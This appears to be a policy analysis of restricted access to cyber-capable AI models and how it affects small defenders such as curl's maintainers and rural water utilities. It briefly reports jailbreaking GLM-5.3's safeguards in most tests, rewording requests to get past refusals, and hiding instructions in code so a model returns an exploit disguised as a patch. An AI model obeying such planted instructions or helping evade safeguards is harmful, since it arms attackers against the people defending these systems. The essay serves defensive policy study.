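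| Open release, attackers arrive later anyway | Month 0 | Month 5 | 0 months | 1 month |

Restriction is the better policy if an open release would have armed attackers by month 2, because it spares large teams two months of exposure and leaves small teams no worse off. If an open release would not have armed attackers until month 5, large teams are safe either way, and restriction is worse because it exposes small teams for four months instead of one.

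Restriction helps small teams only if it delays attackers for longer than it delays those teams. In this example, it delays small teams by four months. It delays attackers by four months in one comparison, so small teams break even, and by only one month in the other, so small teams lose three months. In the worst case, restriction doesn't delay attackers at all, and they arrive in month 5 either way. Small teams would then be exposed for five months with restriction and one month without it.

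Admitting small teams earlier helps them as much as delaying attackers does. If the company let them in after one month instead of four, they would finish in month 7 and be exposed for one month.

In practice, teams usually fix their worst flaws first, so they may remove much of the danger before they finish. A supplier's patch can also protect a small team that has never used the model. But a stronger model can find flaws that earlier ones missed, as GPT-6 Cyber did in Firefox, so defenders have to search and repair again with each new model.

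### When did attackers get a comparable model?

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write for Anthropic that Glasswing had given defenders a head start by late September, but that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Their example is GLM-5.3, Z.ai's open-weight model. Blog Donweb's *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026) reports that it built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

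Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, Axios reported, and published the weights two weeks later, less than five months after Glasswing's launch. Epoch AI's estimate of GLM-5.3's lag suggests that it may not have fully caught up with Mythos Preview, but Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in October and matched the newer Mythos 5. Attackers could therefore download a rough equivalent of Mythos Preview between five and seven months after its first partners got it.

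The lag used to be longer. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months for those it tested in July 2026. CAISI similarly found that GLM-5.2's security skills were comparable to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. It warned in July that its results could not show whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 came close to repeating it in August.

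Anthropic opened Mythos to vetted defenders outside Glasswing on 6 October, six months after the launch. A small team that joined that day and needed six months for repairs would finish in April 2027, after five to seven months of exposure. The restriction would have delayed that team about as long as it delayed attackers. But OpenAI had been offering GPT-5.5 with looser safeguards to verified individuals since the spring, so a small team that could pass OpenAI's checks did not have to wait for Mythos.

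Attackers may not need a comparable model. The security firm XBOW found that many cheaper models can now complete moderately complex hacking tasks that they couldn't six months earlier. A user can run such a model many times for the price of one run of a leading model. Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, told Johnson that with the extra time, cheaper models "come from behind and leapfrog the big frontier model". On tasks that both models always solved, AISI's costs were $6.12 per task for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Opus 4.6.

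The number of vulnerabilities agents find also depends on how they work together. Johnson describes an Anthropic experiment in which Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 searched 15 open-source projects. Agents working separately found 21 vulnerabilities, while agents that shared information found 266 but used about four times as many tokens. An attacker could use the same method with a model anyone can download.

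There is also evidence that other people are finding the same flaws. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs as Mythos without using it. By September, the security company VulnCheck had counted 18 published findings in its *anthropic glasswing receipts* that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them.

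Anthropic is shortening its disclosure deadlines because rediscovery has become so common that the company no longer expects a flaw to stay private for 90 days. Maintainers have had 90 days to fix a flaw before Anthropic publishes the details. From 1 January 2027, they will have 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, according to *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). The company thus acknowledges that the head start on any single flaw is now short, although it gives no rediscovery rate.

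Even so, attackers seem to have done less with these tools than many people feared. According to Blog Donweb, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote on 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. This is weak reassurance, because attackers rarely reveal which model they used and investigations take months. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of their simulated tests, so refusals would not have stopped a determined criminal. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and so has a reason to stress these results, but anyone with the weights can repeat the tests.

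In June 2026, the best open-weight model was well behind Mythos Preview, and restricting access could still give defenders extra time for about two more months. Uren (2026) was therefore too early in arguing that month, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open models had already settled the question.

### What did defenders do with the time?

By 22 May, about 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, mostly in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

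Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model estimated that it had found 23,019 vulnerabilities, and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but agreed that the severity was high or critical for only 1,094 (62.4%).

Repairs came much more slowly. The table compares the May figures from Anthropic and Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, with those Anthropic (2026) published on its dashboard in November.

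| Open-source findings | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 (high or critical only) | 6,376 (all severities) |
| Real, among those checked | 90.6% | 94.2% |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Some of these are probably false alarms, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the November reports without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. Anthropic also misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement. The backlog is still large, and it excludes confirmed flaws that haven't been reported yet. Reviewers had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 of those had been reported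 to maintainers, and Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report all the others.

Anthropic had acknowledged the same problem in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), when it launched its free scanning service. By then it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and checked about 6,000. Several maintainers had asked the company as early as May to send reports more slowly.

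VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much more critical. It counts only 217 fixes, and only 15 new ones between 8 September and 2 November, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings. VulnCheck also traced 442 catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026, and found that attackers had exploited only two of them.

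KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the two patch counts measure different things. Anthropic's public ledger marks 217 entries as "fixed". The count of 629 includes every reported flaw that maintainers have released a patch for, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The larger number is the better measure of repairs. It rose by 208 after VulnCheck's September article, which gave the dashboard's total as 421. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial reason to be critical, though its individual figures are accurate.

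Some of VulnCheck's other criticisms are stronger. The 94.2% rate covers only the 17% of findings that people have checked, and it counts as real both duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Maintainers can reject a much larger share of findings than that rate suggests. The project behind curl, a data transfer tool used by a huge number of programs, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, rated six as low severity and was still assessing nine.

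The number of findings marked as duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 in the same two months. New labelling probably explains part of the increase, but VulnCheck had warned that others would find the flaws while Anthropic's reports were pending.

The count of two exploited vulnerabilities is hard to interpret. It may be low because most of the flaws were of little use to attackers, or because maintainers fixed the useful ones in time. It also does not cover the thousands of findings that are still secret.

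Open-source projects are also the hardest test of whether defenders can use a head start. Teams that own their code did better. One Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Claude Security customers patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks using Opus 4.7, which Anthropic sells publicly. That is more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. The customers' flaws may have been easier to fix, but the comparison suggests that staff and control of the code matter more for repairs than access to the most restricted model. In its own small project, KIberblick checked each of 120 flaws before reporting them to 15 open-source projects, and it says 80% now have a fix.

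Whether the repairs protected anyone else depends on how the software reaches its users. When Cloudflare fixes its own service, its customers are protected at once, and Firefox usually updates itself. Mythos Preview found a flaw in the wolfSSL code library that would let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. wolfSSL has a patch, but the library runs on billions of devices, and each manufacturer has to include the new version in an update that the owner then installs. Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release the fix, which may be long before a hospital or utility has it.

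### Saxe's case for wide access

Joshua Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that restricting access makes everyone less safe. He writes that a new capability is available to both attackers and defenders, so the outcome depends on who adopts it fastest and how. He thinks defenders are better placed because there are far more of them, they have more computing power, and they control the software under attack, so they can check it before release.

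Saxe also thinks defenders have more to gain from AI than attackers do. Skilled, well-funded attackers can already get into almost any organisation with ordinary methods, so AI adds less to what they can do. Defenders are losing, which gives them a strong reason to adopt AI quickly. He points out that AI has been able to write convincing scam messages for several years without transforming crime.

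He argues that restricting closed models would not stop attackers anyway, because open-weight models are only months behind, and attackers can remove their safety training and train them further for hacking. Closed models are less attractive to attackers because a company's staff can monitor their activity and block their accounts. He concludes that companies should offer their strongest security capabilities widely, monitor for abuse and respond to it quickly. He also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models. He accepts that this would help some attackers, but he considers it more dangerous to have Chinese models running commands on the West's servers.

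In terms of the model above, Saxe expects attackers to arrive in month 5 even if access is restricted. If he is right, restriction mainly delays small teams.

The strongest reply accepts most of this but disputes how well monitoring works. An attacker needs the model only until it has produced an exploit, which still works after the company closes the account. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took over several clusters in about a day. Defenders need weeks or months to fix vulnerabilities that a model can find in hours. In May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of models like Mythos Preview. A wide release that spring could therefore have armed attackers in month 2, before even the large teams had finished.

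Saxe's claim that attackers will avoid monitored models is also doubtful. His own article, *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, cites Anthropic's reports of criminals and spies using Claude, a monitored model, as an agent. The article argues that privately run models are the greater threat because nobody can monitor them. This argument supports his view that restrictions on closed models miss the main danger, but it is hard to reconcile with his call for more powerful open-weight releases.

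Safeguards have improved since May. In tests by Fasano and colleagues, the simple techniques that got past GLM-5.3 failed against Claude models with safeguards. But Claude's safeguards work partly by blocking requests, including many from defenders. Saxe wants companies to allow security work and monitor it for abuse instead. Neither company has published evidence that monitoring alone could catch an attacker quickly enough.

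The reply is most convincing in the first months after a large jump in capability, when large software makers can fix a lot of widely used code and attackers have no equivalent model. It is much less convincing once attackers can download one, because an attacker whom Anthropic bans can switch to GLM-5.3. Under the differential access framework, a company may do better to promote access to as many defenders as possible once open models match its own. By December, open models roughly matched Mythos 5, but not Mythos 5.2 or GPT-6 Cyber.

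## What happens to small defending teams?

A small defending team faces three kinds of risk, and restricting access to models affects each one differently. The first is flaws in software that many others also use, such as Linux or a web browser. The second is flaws in the team's own code and settings, such as a pump controller that anyone on the internet can reach. The third is a live attack, which somebody has to notice and stop.

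If Microsoft uses a restricted model to find a flaw in Windows, every small team that installs the patch benefits. But Microsoft won't check whether a village's pump controller has a weak password, or read the village's logs during an intrusion. Restricted access can therefore reduce the risk from flaws in shared software, but it does little about insecure local settings or active intrusions unless the team, or someone working for it, can use a capable model.

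### How far other people's patches reach

A patch usually passes through several organisations before it protects a small team. In early May 2026, Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data transfer tool curl, received the results of a scan with Anthropic's Mythos model. The scan led to one confirmed low-severity vulnerability, which the project planned to publish with the release due in late June. Linux distributions, phone makers and application developers then have to put the new version into their own products. Stenberg (2026) says Apple has included curl in its operating systems for 25 years but has never used a very recent version.

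Some defenders never receive a patch. Stenberg describes meeting with a large American power infrastructure company whose vulnerability scanner had found an old copy of curl's library in a Windows system folder. The company asked him to update it, but he couldn't because another application had installed the file, and only the people who built that copy could replace it without risk of breaking the application. A small utility without a scanner or IT staff might never learn that it has the same file.

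The problem is worse for water systems. Joshua Corman, who leads a project that helps water utilities prepare for destructive attacks, told a congressional subcommittee in May that many of these systems run old software and hardware, some of which nobody maintains any more (*Research-Driven Resilience*, 2026). He also warned that the industrial control systems that run pumps and valves often contain open-source libraries, and that records of which products contain which libraries are poor. Even if a volunteer fixes a library within days, the maker of a pump controller might not realise that its product needs the fix.

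Corman pointed out that Project Glasswing's first group included no makers of industrial control systems. Anthropic's June expansion covered water and power and included many vendors, but the company did not name them, so it is unclear whether any of them make these systems.

In May, Anthropic wrote that high- and critical-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. That average presumably covers only the flaws that already had a patch, which were 75 of the 530 Anthropic had reported at those severities. The slow cases were still unpatched, so the real average is probably longer. The average also leaves out the time users take to install the fix. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found something "fishy" about the data and criticised Anthropic for not releasing the details.

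More patches also mean more work for the people who install them. Stenberg estimates that curl has about thirty billion installations, and says that every vulnerability the project publishes makes security teams everywhere check and update their systems. A large company can automate much of this, but a town's only IT worker may have to fit it in between other jobs.

### What admission costs a small team

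An organisation that applies to Anthropic or OpenAI has to prove its identity, set up the required login controls and have someone read the terms. For offensive work, it also has to show that it has the skills and permission to test systems. Most of this takes about the same effort whether the organisation has two security workers or two hundred, though a larger team needs more security keys and background checks.

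The table below uses illustrative figures for the time an application takes: 4 hours to collect documents, 10 to review the terms, 20 to set up the controls and 6 to prepare evidence, for a total of 40.

| Applicant | Hours available for security each year | Share used by the application |
|---|---|---|
| Company with 20 full-time security staff | 36,000 | 0.1% |
| Two-person testing firm | 3,600 | 1.1% |
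| Volunteer with five hours a week | 250 | 16% |
| Utility operator with two hours a week for security | 100 | 40% |

The volunteer would need much less than 40 hours. An individual has no company registration to prove or staff accounts to manage, and Anthropic turns on access automatically for approved members with a personal plan. After an organisation on Anthropic's developer platform is approved, an administrator must still choose a workspace other than the default, add only the users who need access, and fix any setting that fails the security requirements before the access works.

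A team that wants both companies' models has to apply twice, and it may have to change its systems again when the rules change, as Anthropic's will on 15 December. A larger company can give this work to a compliance department, but in a small team it usually takes time from the person who installs patches.

Ordinary security tools have the same problem. In *Written Testimony of Nicole Tisdale*, Tisdale (2026) told the same subcommittee that small communities pay three to five times as much per resident for these tools as large ones do. She helped design the federal cybersecurity grant programme for states and towns while working at the White House, but now thinks it fails rural water systems. The competitive application favours places with professional grant writers. Successful applicants must also spend their own money first and claim it back later, which a utility with little cash may be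 unable to do.

### Why a fair ranking still favours large organisations

When only a few organisations can have a model, it makes sense to start with those where it would protect the most people. A simple version of this calculation is:

benefit = people who depend on the organisation × fall in the chance of a serious attack

Suppose a vendor's pump controllers serve 10 million people, and a model would cut the yearly chance of a serious attack through them from 1% to 0.9%. The expected number of people affected each year would fall by 10,000. Suppose the same model would cut the yearly chance of a serious attack on a rural utility from 20% to 5%. The utility serves 2,500 people, so the expected number affected would fall by only 375. The vendor ranks far ahead by this measure, even though the model would reduce its risk by only 0.1 percentage points, compared with 15 for the utility.

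The utility comes last in this ranking because it is small, not because the ranking is biased against it. Tisdale says the United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems and that more than 81% of them serve fewer than 3,300 people. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its Glasswing partners, an attack could affect 100 million people, far more than an attack on any one of those 40,000 or so small utilities could.

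Ranking small utilities one by one understates how much they matter as a group, because many use the same equipment and make the same mistakes. In 2023, hackers linked to Iran got into the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, by exploiting one brand of controller. Corman says that hackers defaced systems at utilities across the country in the same period. A ranking can account for this by giving priority to the controller's maker, but the maker cannot change a weak password at each plant.

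Counting a utility's customers also leaves out who they are. Hospitals cannot work for long without water, so Corman's project concentrates on the utilities that supply them. Tisdale adds that more than 400 American military installations depend on civilian water systems, many of them rural.

A defender's ranking matters less for admission than it did in the spring. Anthropic now lets any defender apply for its lower tier, so a utility doesn't have to outrank a vendor to get in. Ranking still matters for scarce help, such as visits from Anthropic's engineers.

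### A rural water utility

Tisdale describes the typical staff of a utility that serves 2,500 people as one operator, sometimes with a part-time helper. The operator runs the treatment plant, drives the truck, reads the meters and answers the phone. Help will be hard to hire, because rural cybersecurity jobs take about 70% longer to fill than other IT jobs. More than half of rural water operators also plan to retire within ten years.

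The utility could probably meet Anthropic's conditions for Defense Access if the operator found time to apply. Price is unlikely to stop it either, since asking a model about a setting costs only a few cents.

But approval would not change much. The utility probably writes no software, so it has no code to scan, and it needs the equipment's maker to repair flaws in its controllers. It can fix its own settings. In an April advisory, RCAP (2026), an organisation that helps rural communities with water, blamed small systems' exposure on limited security resources and reliance on remote access tools. A general model with standard safeguards can explain how to turn off an unused remote login, but the operator still has to know that the login exists and be confident that turning it off won't stop the pumps.

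Basic failings are common in the water sector. The Aspen Institute's *Cybersecurity on Tap* cites a 2024 warning from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that over 70% of the water systems it inspected had violated a section of the Safe Drinking Water Act that covers risk assessments and emergency plans. Larger utilities have serious problems too. The EPA found critical or high-risk vulnerabilities in 97 drinking water systems that together serve 26 million people, an average of about 268,000 each.

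The first difficulty in a live attack is noticing it. Chinese military hackers spent at least nine months undetected inside the systems of the water and electricity utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. A model might have spotted them sooner, but only if the utility had recorded the right logs and someone had set up the model to read them. Tisdale says many rural utilities don't even have the internet connection to run modern security tools. When ransomware hit the treatment plant in Minot, North Dakota, this spring, trained staff ran the plant on manual controls for several hours, without needing AI, and the water stayed safe.

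A small utility may also not hear about vulnerabilities that others find. According to Corman, only about 420 of the country's 53,000 community water systems (less than 1%) belong to WaterISAC, the sector's information-sharing group. WaterISAC is now running a pilot with the National Rural Water Association that gives some small utilities free membership. Their operators could then at least learn from alerts which controllers need a patch.

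### A two-person penetration-testing firm

A firm with two penetration testers has the skills to use an offensive-capable model, but standard safeguards block much of the work its clients pay for. Defense Access would not be enough, because Anthropic reserves penetration testing for its Red Team tier.

If a two-person firm has no accreditation or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability, it has to qualify under Anthropic's rules for smaller firms. These require two certified testers, so both partners need a certificate. They also require the firm to have been registered for a year, so a firm founded six months ago would not qualify even if both partners had spent ten years doing the same work for a large company.

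The security conditions are demanding, but the partners could meet them. Among other things, they need accounts on the company's own domain and limits on which outside addresses their devices can contact. If this took 40 hours, it would use about 1% of their working year, which a busy firm could spare.

The wait may cost the firm more. The Red Team review currently takes more than two weeks, and the partners then have to apply again for permission to serve clients, which takes about another week. If a client wants a test next week, a competitor that already has access will probably get the job. The firm could qualify for Defense Access in the meantime, but that wouldn't allow it to run the test.

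The rule that clients may see only finished, reviewed work should cause little trouble, because penetration testers normally deliver their results that way.

Daybreak is less useful to this firm because members cannot use it to serve customers. The partners could also rent a server and run an open-weight model, which would be weaker than the newest restricted models but would need no approval.

These barriers also affect towns that depend on outside firms for security testing. If small local firms cannot get access to the models, a town may have to pay more for a larger firm or accept a less thorough test.

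### A volunteer who maintains a widely used library

A volunteer can apply for Defense Access as an individual, with a photo ID and a paid plan. Under the rules Anthropic published in October, subscribers to Pro, the cheapest paid plan, had to buy extra usage credits to use Mythos 5.1 because the plan's normal allowance did not cover it. A volunteer could also use a public model with standard safeguards, since Anthropic says these models can review code and find vulnerabilities in the user's own source code.

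The main problem for volunteer maintainers is that other people have these models too. In early 2026, maintainers mostly complained about bad reports. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) described inboxes full of AI-written reports that lacked details and whose senders often could not answer questions about them. The curl project had stopped paying rewards for vulnerabilities on 1 February because of such reports.

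The quality improved within weeks, but the number of reports kept rising. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote in April that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate and that 15 to 16% described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI tools became common. Many of the others described ordinary bugs. Maintainers of more than twenty other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him in a social media poll that they saw the same trend. Because the poll was informal, it doesn't show how common the problem is among smaller projects.

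Good reports take longer to deal with than obvious nonsense. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which supports open-source projects, says that each good report may take hours or days to evaluate (*The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery*, 2026). If a report takes three hours and 15.5% are real, a maintainer spends about 19 hours checking reports for each vulnerability confirmed. A volunteer with five hours a week would fall behind with two reports a week, even without writing any patches.

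On one day in May, curl received 18 reports, as many as it used to get in two months, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*. Later that month, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The pressure* that the project was averaging more than one a day. He is paid to work on curl full time and already worked about 50 hours a week, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours. A maintainer with another job would have much less time to handle so many reports.

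Duplicate reports add to the work. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same flaws with the same tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. By November, Anthropic alone had reported flaws to 680 open-source projects, an average of seven or eight per project, according to its disclosure dashboard.

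curl's maintainers responded by changing how they work. They refused all vulnerability reports in July, and Stenberg called it possibly their best decision in a long while. Existing customers still got support, but no new company bought a support contract to get the same protection. In August, he said it was too early to know whether attackers had benefited. After one batch of 45 reports, the team also described how it was raising its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability (Stenberg, in *A gold ceremony to remember*).

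The curl project now handles low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that anyone can help assess them. A flaw and its fix may therefore be visible for several weeks before the release that contains the fix. Stenberg's approach is reasonable if many people can find the same flaws with AI anyway. But a small team that waits for the official release will be exposed during those weeks to anyone who reads curl's public issue tracker.

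### Small teams that gained

Despite the strain, curl's code has improved. Stenberg says scans with several commercial AI tools led to 200 to 300 fixes over eight to ten months. The tools found about a dozen confirmed vulnerabilities, and outside researchers have found many more. Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] June 26, 2026* reports that one flaw had been in curl for more than 25 years. In October, the project brought its next release forward by a few weeks to fix a high-severity flaw, which is rare for curl, and 21 less serious ones.

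Little of this required the maintainers to use a restricted model themselves. Anthropic had offered Stenberg access to Mythos through the Linux Foundation, and he signed the contract but never received it. Instead, someone who already had access used Mythos to scan curl for him. He was happy with this arrangement because he would not have had much time to experiment with the model.

The Mythos report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in about 178,000 lines of curl's code. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, treated another as an ordinary bug and rejected the other three. Earlier tools had already found many of curl's flaws, so this result doesn't prove that Mythos was worse than those tools.

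Outside experts can help in the same way. An engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, spent a week examining curl and listed 22 issues (Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*). By mid-June, the maintainers were treating one as a confirmed vulnerability. The maintainers got the results without applying for anything, though they still had to assess and fix all 22.

Andrew O'Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that vetted access helps companies with compliance budgets, while independent maintainers receive the resulting reports. This fairly describes how the work is divided, but curl's experience suggests that opening the models to everyone would not reduce the number of reports and might well increase it. Stenberg asked that companies using curl pay for more developers.

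### Is access the main problem?

Many people who work with small teams would say that too few staff and weak basic security hold these teams back more than lack of access to a model does. The best evidence is a pilot that gave water utilities free security training. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* reports that 113 utilities expressed interest, 72 started and 43 finished. The course covered passwords, updates, phishing and safe file storage, and most utilities needed much longer than the planned six weeks.

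In a survey of 57 participants, 26 said a lack of security staff might stop them from acting on the training, 24 cited a lack of money and 13 a lack of guidance. The utilities that dropped out gave no reasons, so the institute inferred from the others that they lacked time and staff. The institute doesn't sell AI models, but it does provide the kind of hands-on help it recommends expanding. Even so, if fewer than four in ten interested utilities can finish a free basic course, few are likely to complete an access application and then use the model well.

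Help from a person can benefit a small team a lot. The East Rio Hondo Water Supply Corporation, a rural Texas utility with about 9,300 customers, chose an employee with no security background to lead the training. With the institute's materials and a coach, that employee taught the staff to recognise and handle phishing emails.

A model could provide some of this help by explaining an alert or drafting an emergency plan. The shortage of staff is therefore also a reason to give small teams better tools, as long as someone has time to use them. A general model can already do most of this for the water utility, so it needs staff more than admission to a restricted tier. The volunteer maintainer mainly lacks time. The testing firm has skilled staff, but the safeguards block its main business, so removing the access barrier would help it immediately.

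The institute found similar course completion rates at small, medium-sized and large utilities, which suggests that large ones also lack time for security. But it did not measure which utilities patched faster or suffered fewer attacks. Corman and Tisdale describe staffing and individual attacks, and Anthropic counts patches without separating small projects from large ones. None of them compared how small and large teams fared with and without a restricted model, so their evidence cannot show how much the restrictions harm small teams.

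## How could more teams benefit without open access to the models?

curl's maintainers never got to use Mythos, but they did get the results of a Mythos scan because someone with access ran it for them. Other small teams could get help in similar ways, through software products, security firms, public bodies or temporary access during an attack.

### Receiving results without prompting the model

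With output-only access, a team receives a result, such as a patch or an alert, from a model it cannot prompt directly. Claude Security works this way. An administrator on a Claude Enterprise plan turns it on, and a user chooses a code repository for Mythos to scan. Mythos returns a list of findings, each with a category from a standard catalogue of weaknesses, ratings for severity and confidence, and a suggested fix.

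The user can then open Claude Code to fix the flaws, but only with the models the organisation already has there. The scan does not give anyone access to Mythos elsewhere. A team may therefore have a stronger model for finding flaws than for fixing them, even though fixing them is harder.

In August, Anthropic said it was also working with security companies to put Mythos inside their products. A customer might click a button to repair a flaw, and the product would then write the prompt, send the code to the model and show the customer a patch. The customer would have no text box for requesting an exploit.

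Letting teams use the model through a button in a vendor's product lowers the risk of misuse. People who try to get past a model's safeguards usually reword a request until one version works, and they can't do that with a button. The AI company can also vet the vendor instead of each of the vendor's customers.

Some risk remains. A criminal could upload a copy of someone else's open-source code and receive a list of its flaws. Anthropic intends the scans for code that the customer owns, but public code looks the same whoever uploads it. A patch also shows where the flaw is, and an attacker could then use an open-weight model to write the exploit. Users might also hide instructions in their code to try to make the model return an exploit disguised as a patch. Anthropic says it and its partners have measures to keep the model on task.

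A developer could reduce these risks by limiting the model as well as the interface. It could use distillation to train a smaller model that copies only the behaviour needed for a particular job, such as sorting alerts. Someone who got past the interface would then reach a less capable model. The 2025 framework for differential access suggests this, but says researchers still need to show that such a model can be both limited and useful.

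Output-only access suits tasks with predictable results, such as the repairs Claude Security customers have made to their own code. It is much less suited to forensics, which reconstructs what an intruder did. Hugging Face's responders had to separate real damage from decoys, and each answer could raise a new question. A product could offer set reports, such as a timeline or a list of stolen credentials, but its designers can't foresee every question. Claude Security also can't help a water utility with a pump controller whose code belongs to the manufacturer.

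### Hiring someone who has access

A managed security provider monitors and protects many clients' systems for a fee. In its April 2026 action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI planned to reach smaller hospitals, school districts and water utilities through these providers, as well as through large security vendors, sector organisations and CISA-supported programmes. Many of these smaller organisations could not operate the models themselves.

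By September, OpenAI's partners offered more than 35 products and services that used its Daybreak models. The partners run some of these services themselves, so clients don't need staff who can direct a model. OpenAI also reported that 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval to use Daybreak directly. Neither figure shows how many small teams benefit. OpenAI aimed the partner products at enterprises, and its announcement gave no prices or client numbers.

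Sharing a provider lowers each utility's costs. Watching a network day and night takes about five full-time analysts, who would cost $900,000 a year if each worked 1,800 hours at $100 an hour. If 100 utilities shared them, each would pay $9,000 a year before software, model use and profit, or 18% of the hypothetical utility's $50,000 security budget. With only 20 clients, each would pay $45,000. Sharing also saves time on the application to an AI company, since 40 hours of work spread over 100 clients is 24 minutes each.

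Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models*, advises providers to settle in advance which of a client's systems they may test and who can authorise riskier actions, and to record what the model did. She warns small providers without offensive specialists not to treat Daybreak Red as a shortcut into penetration testing, and suggests bringing in a specialist firm instead. This advice is good for towns too, because an inexperienced provider with a powerful model could break something that the town cannot repair.

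Open-source maintainers can get similar help without becoming a security firm's client. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named four specialist firms as the first recipients of the company's $10 million in credits. Socket and Semgrep work on software supply chain security, while Calif and Trail of Bits use AI models alongside human experts to find vulnerabilities.

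Trail of Bits also works with OpenAI on Patch the Planet, in which experts check the model's findings and test patches before maintainers review them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page gives these results:

- 65 open-source projects under review
- 1,885 findings
- 661 patches produced
- 458 patches accepted by maintainers

Maintainers accepted 69% of the patches, equal to 24% of the findings. By comparison, they had patched 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported by November. The comparison is rough because the two programmes count different things and OpenAI chose which projects to help. But maintainers can probably deal with a tested patch much faster than a report without one. OpenAI puts its total support for open-source security at $17 million, including credits and work outside Patch the Planet.

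### Four schemes from 2025

Two of the four example schemes in the differential access framework resemble programmes that AI companies later built. In one, verified security researchers get help with exploits while filters block the same requests from everyone else, much as in Daybreak and Anthropic's verification programme. The framework suggests that governments could limit the legal liability of developers who run such a scheme with suitable safeguards.

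Another scheme gives a small group of major software makers and security companies early access, as Project Glasswing did. These companies would use the model to find flaws before they release their software, so that customers have fewer patches to install. Competitors may need legal protection to cooperate this closely, and according to the framework, such protection could give established firms an unfair advantage.

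A utility would probably benefit most from an "accelerator" for companies that make security products for critical infrastructure. These companies need time to build and test a product, so AI developers would give them early access and higher usage limits. Governments would provide places to test the products and help operators learn to use them. A utility could then buy a tool that lists its equipment or finds unsafe settings, without applying for access to a model. But the utility would have to wait for the tool, and someone would still have to act on the results.

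The most restrictive scheme is attack testing as a service. The model's owner, which could be a government, gives almost no one else access to the model and uses it to attack clients' systems with their permission. The attacks imitate those of a skilled state, and the client receives a report on what worked. If the techniques are secret, the report may contain only general lessons.

This service would give clients evidence about their own systems that a vendor's patch cannot provide, but they would have to let the operator into sensitive systems. If an intelligence agency ran the tests, clients might fear that it would keep their flaws for its own use. If a company ran them, the organisations that need them most might not be able to afford them. Under the framework, the service is mainly for large, important defenders. A rural utility that already has a list of unfixed problems would gain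 little from a longer list, and a test on live pumps could interrupt the water supply.

### Emergency access

A team under attack may need a model with looser safeguards within hours. Under the general method the framework describes, a defender asks for extra capabilities for a specific purpose, and the developer may monitor their use more closely. OpenAI's help after the attacks on American water systems was a partial version of this.

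A regular emergency scheme could work like this:

1. A hospital registers its contacts and sets up secure logins before anything happens.
2. During an attack, it calls the AI company, which checks the request with a known contact or a body such as CISA.
3. The company loosens the safeguards for 72 hours, for work such as analysing logs and malware but not for attacking other systems.
4. The company keeps a record of the requests and reviews it afterwards.

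The main danger is an attacker who pretends to be a victim. An intruder who controls a hospital's email could send the request from a real account, so the company would have to confirm it by calling a number it already had.

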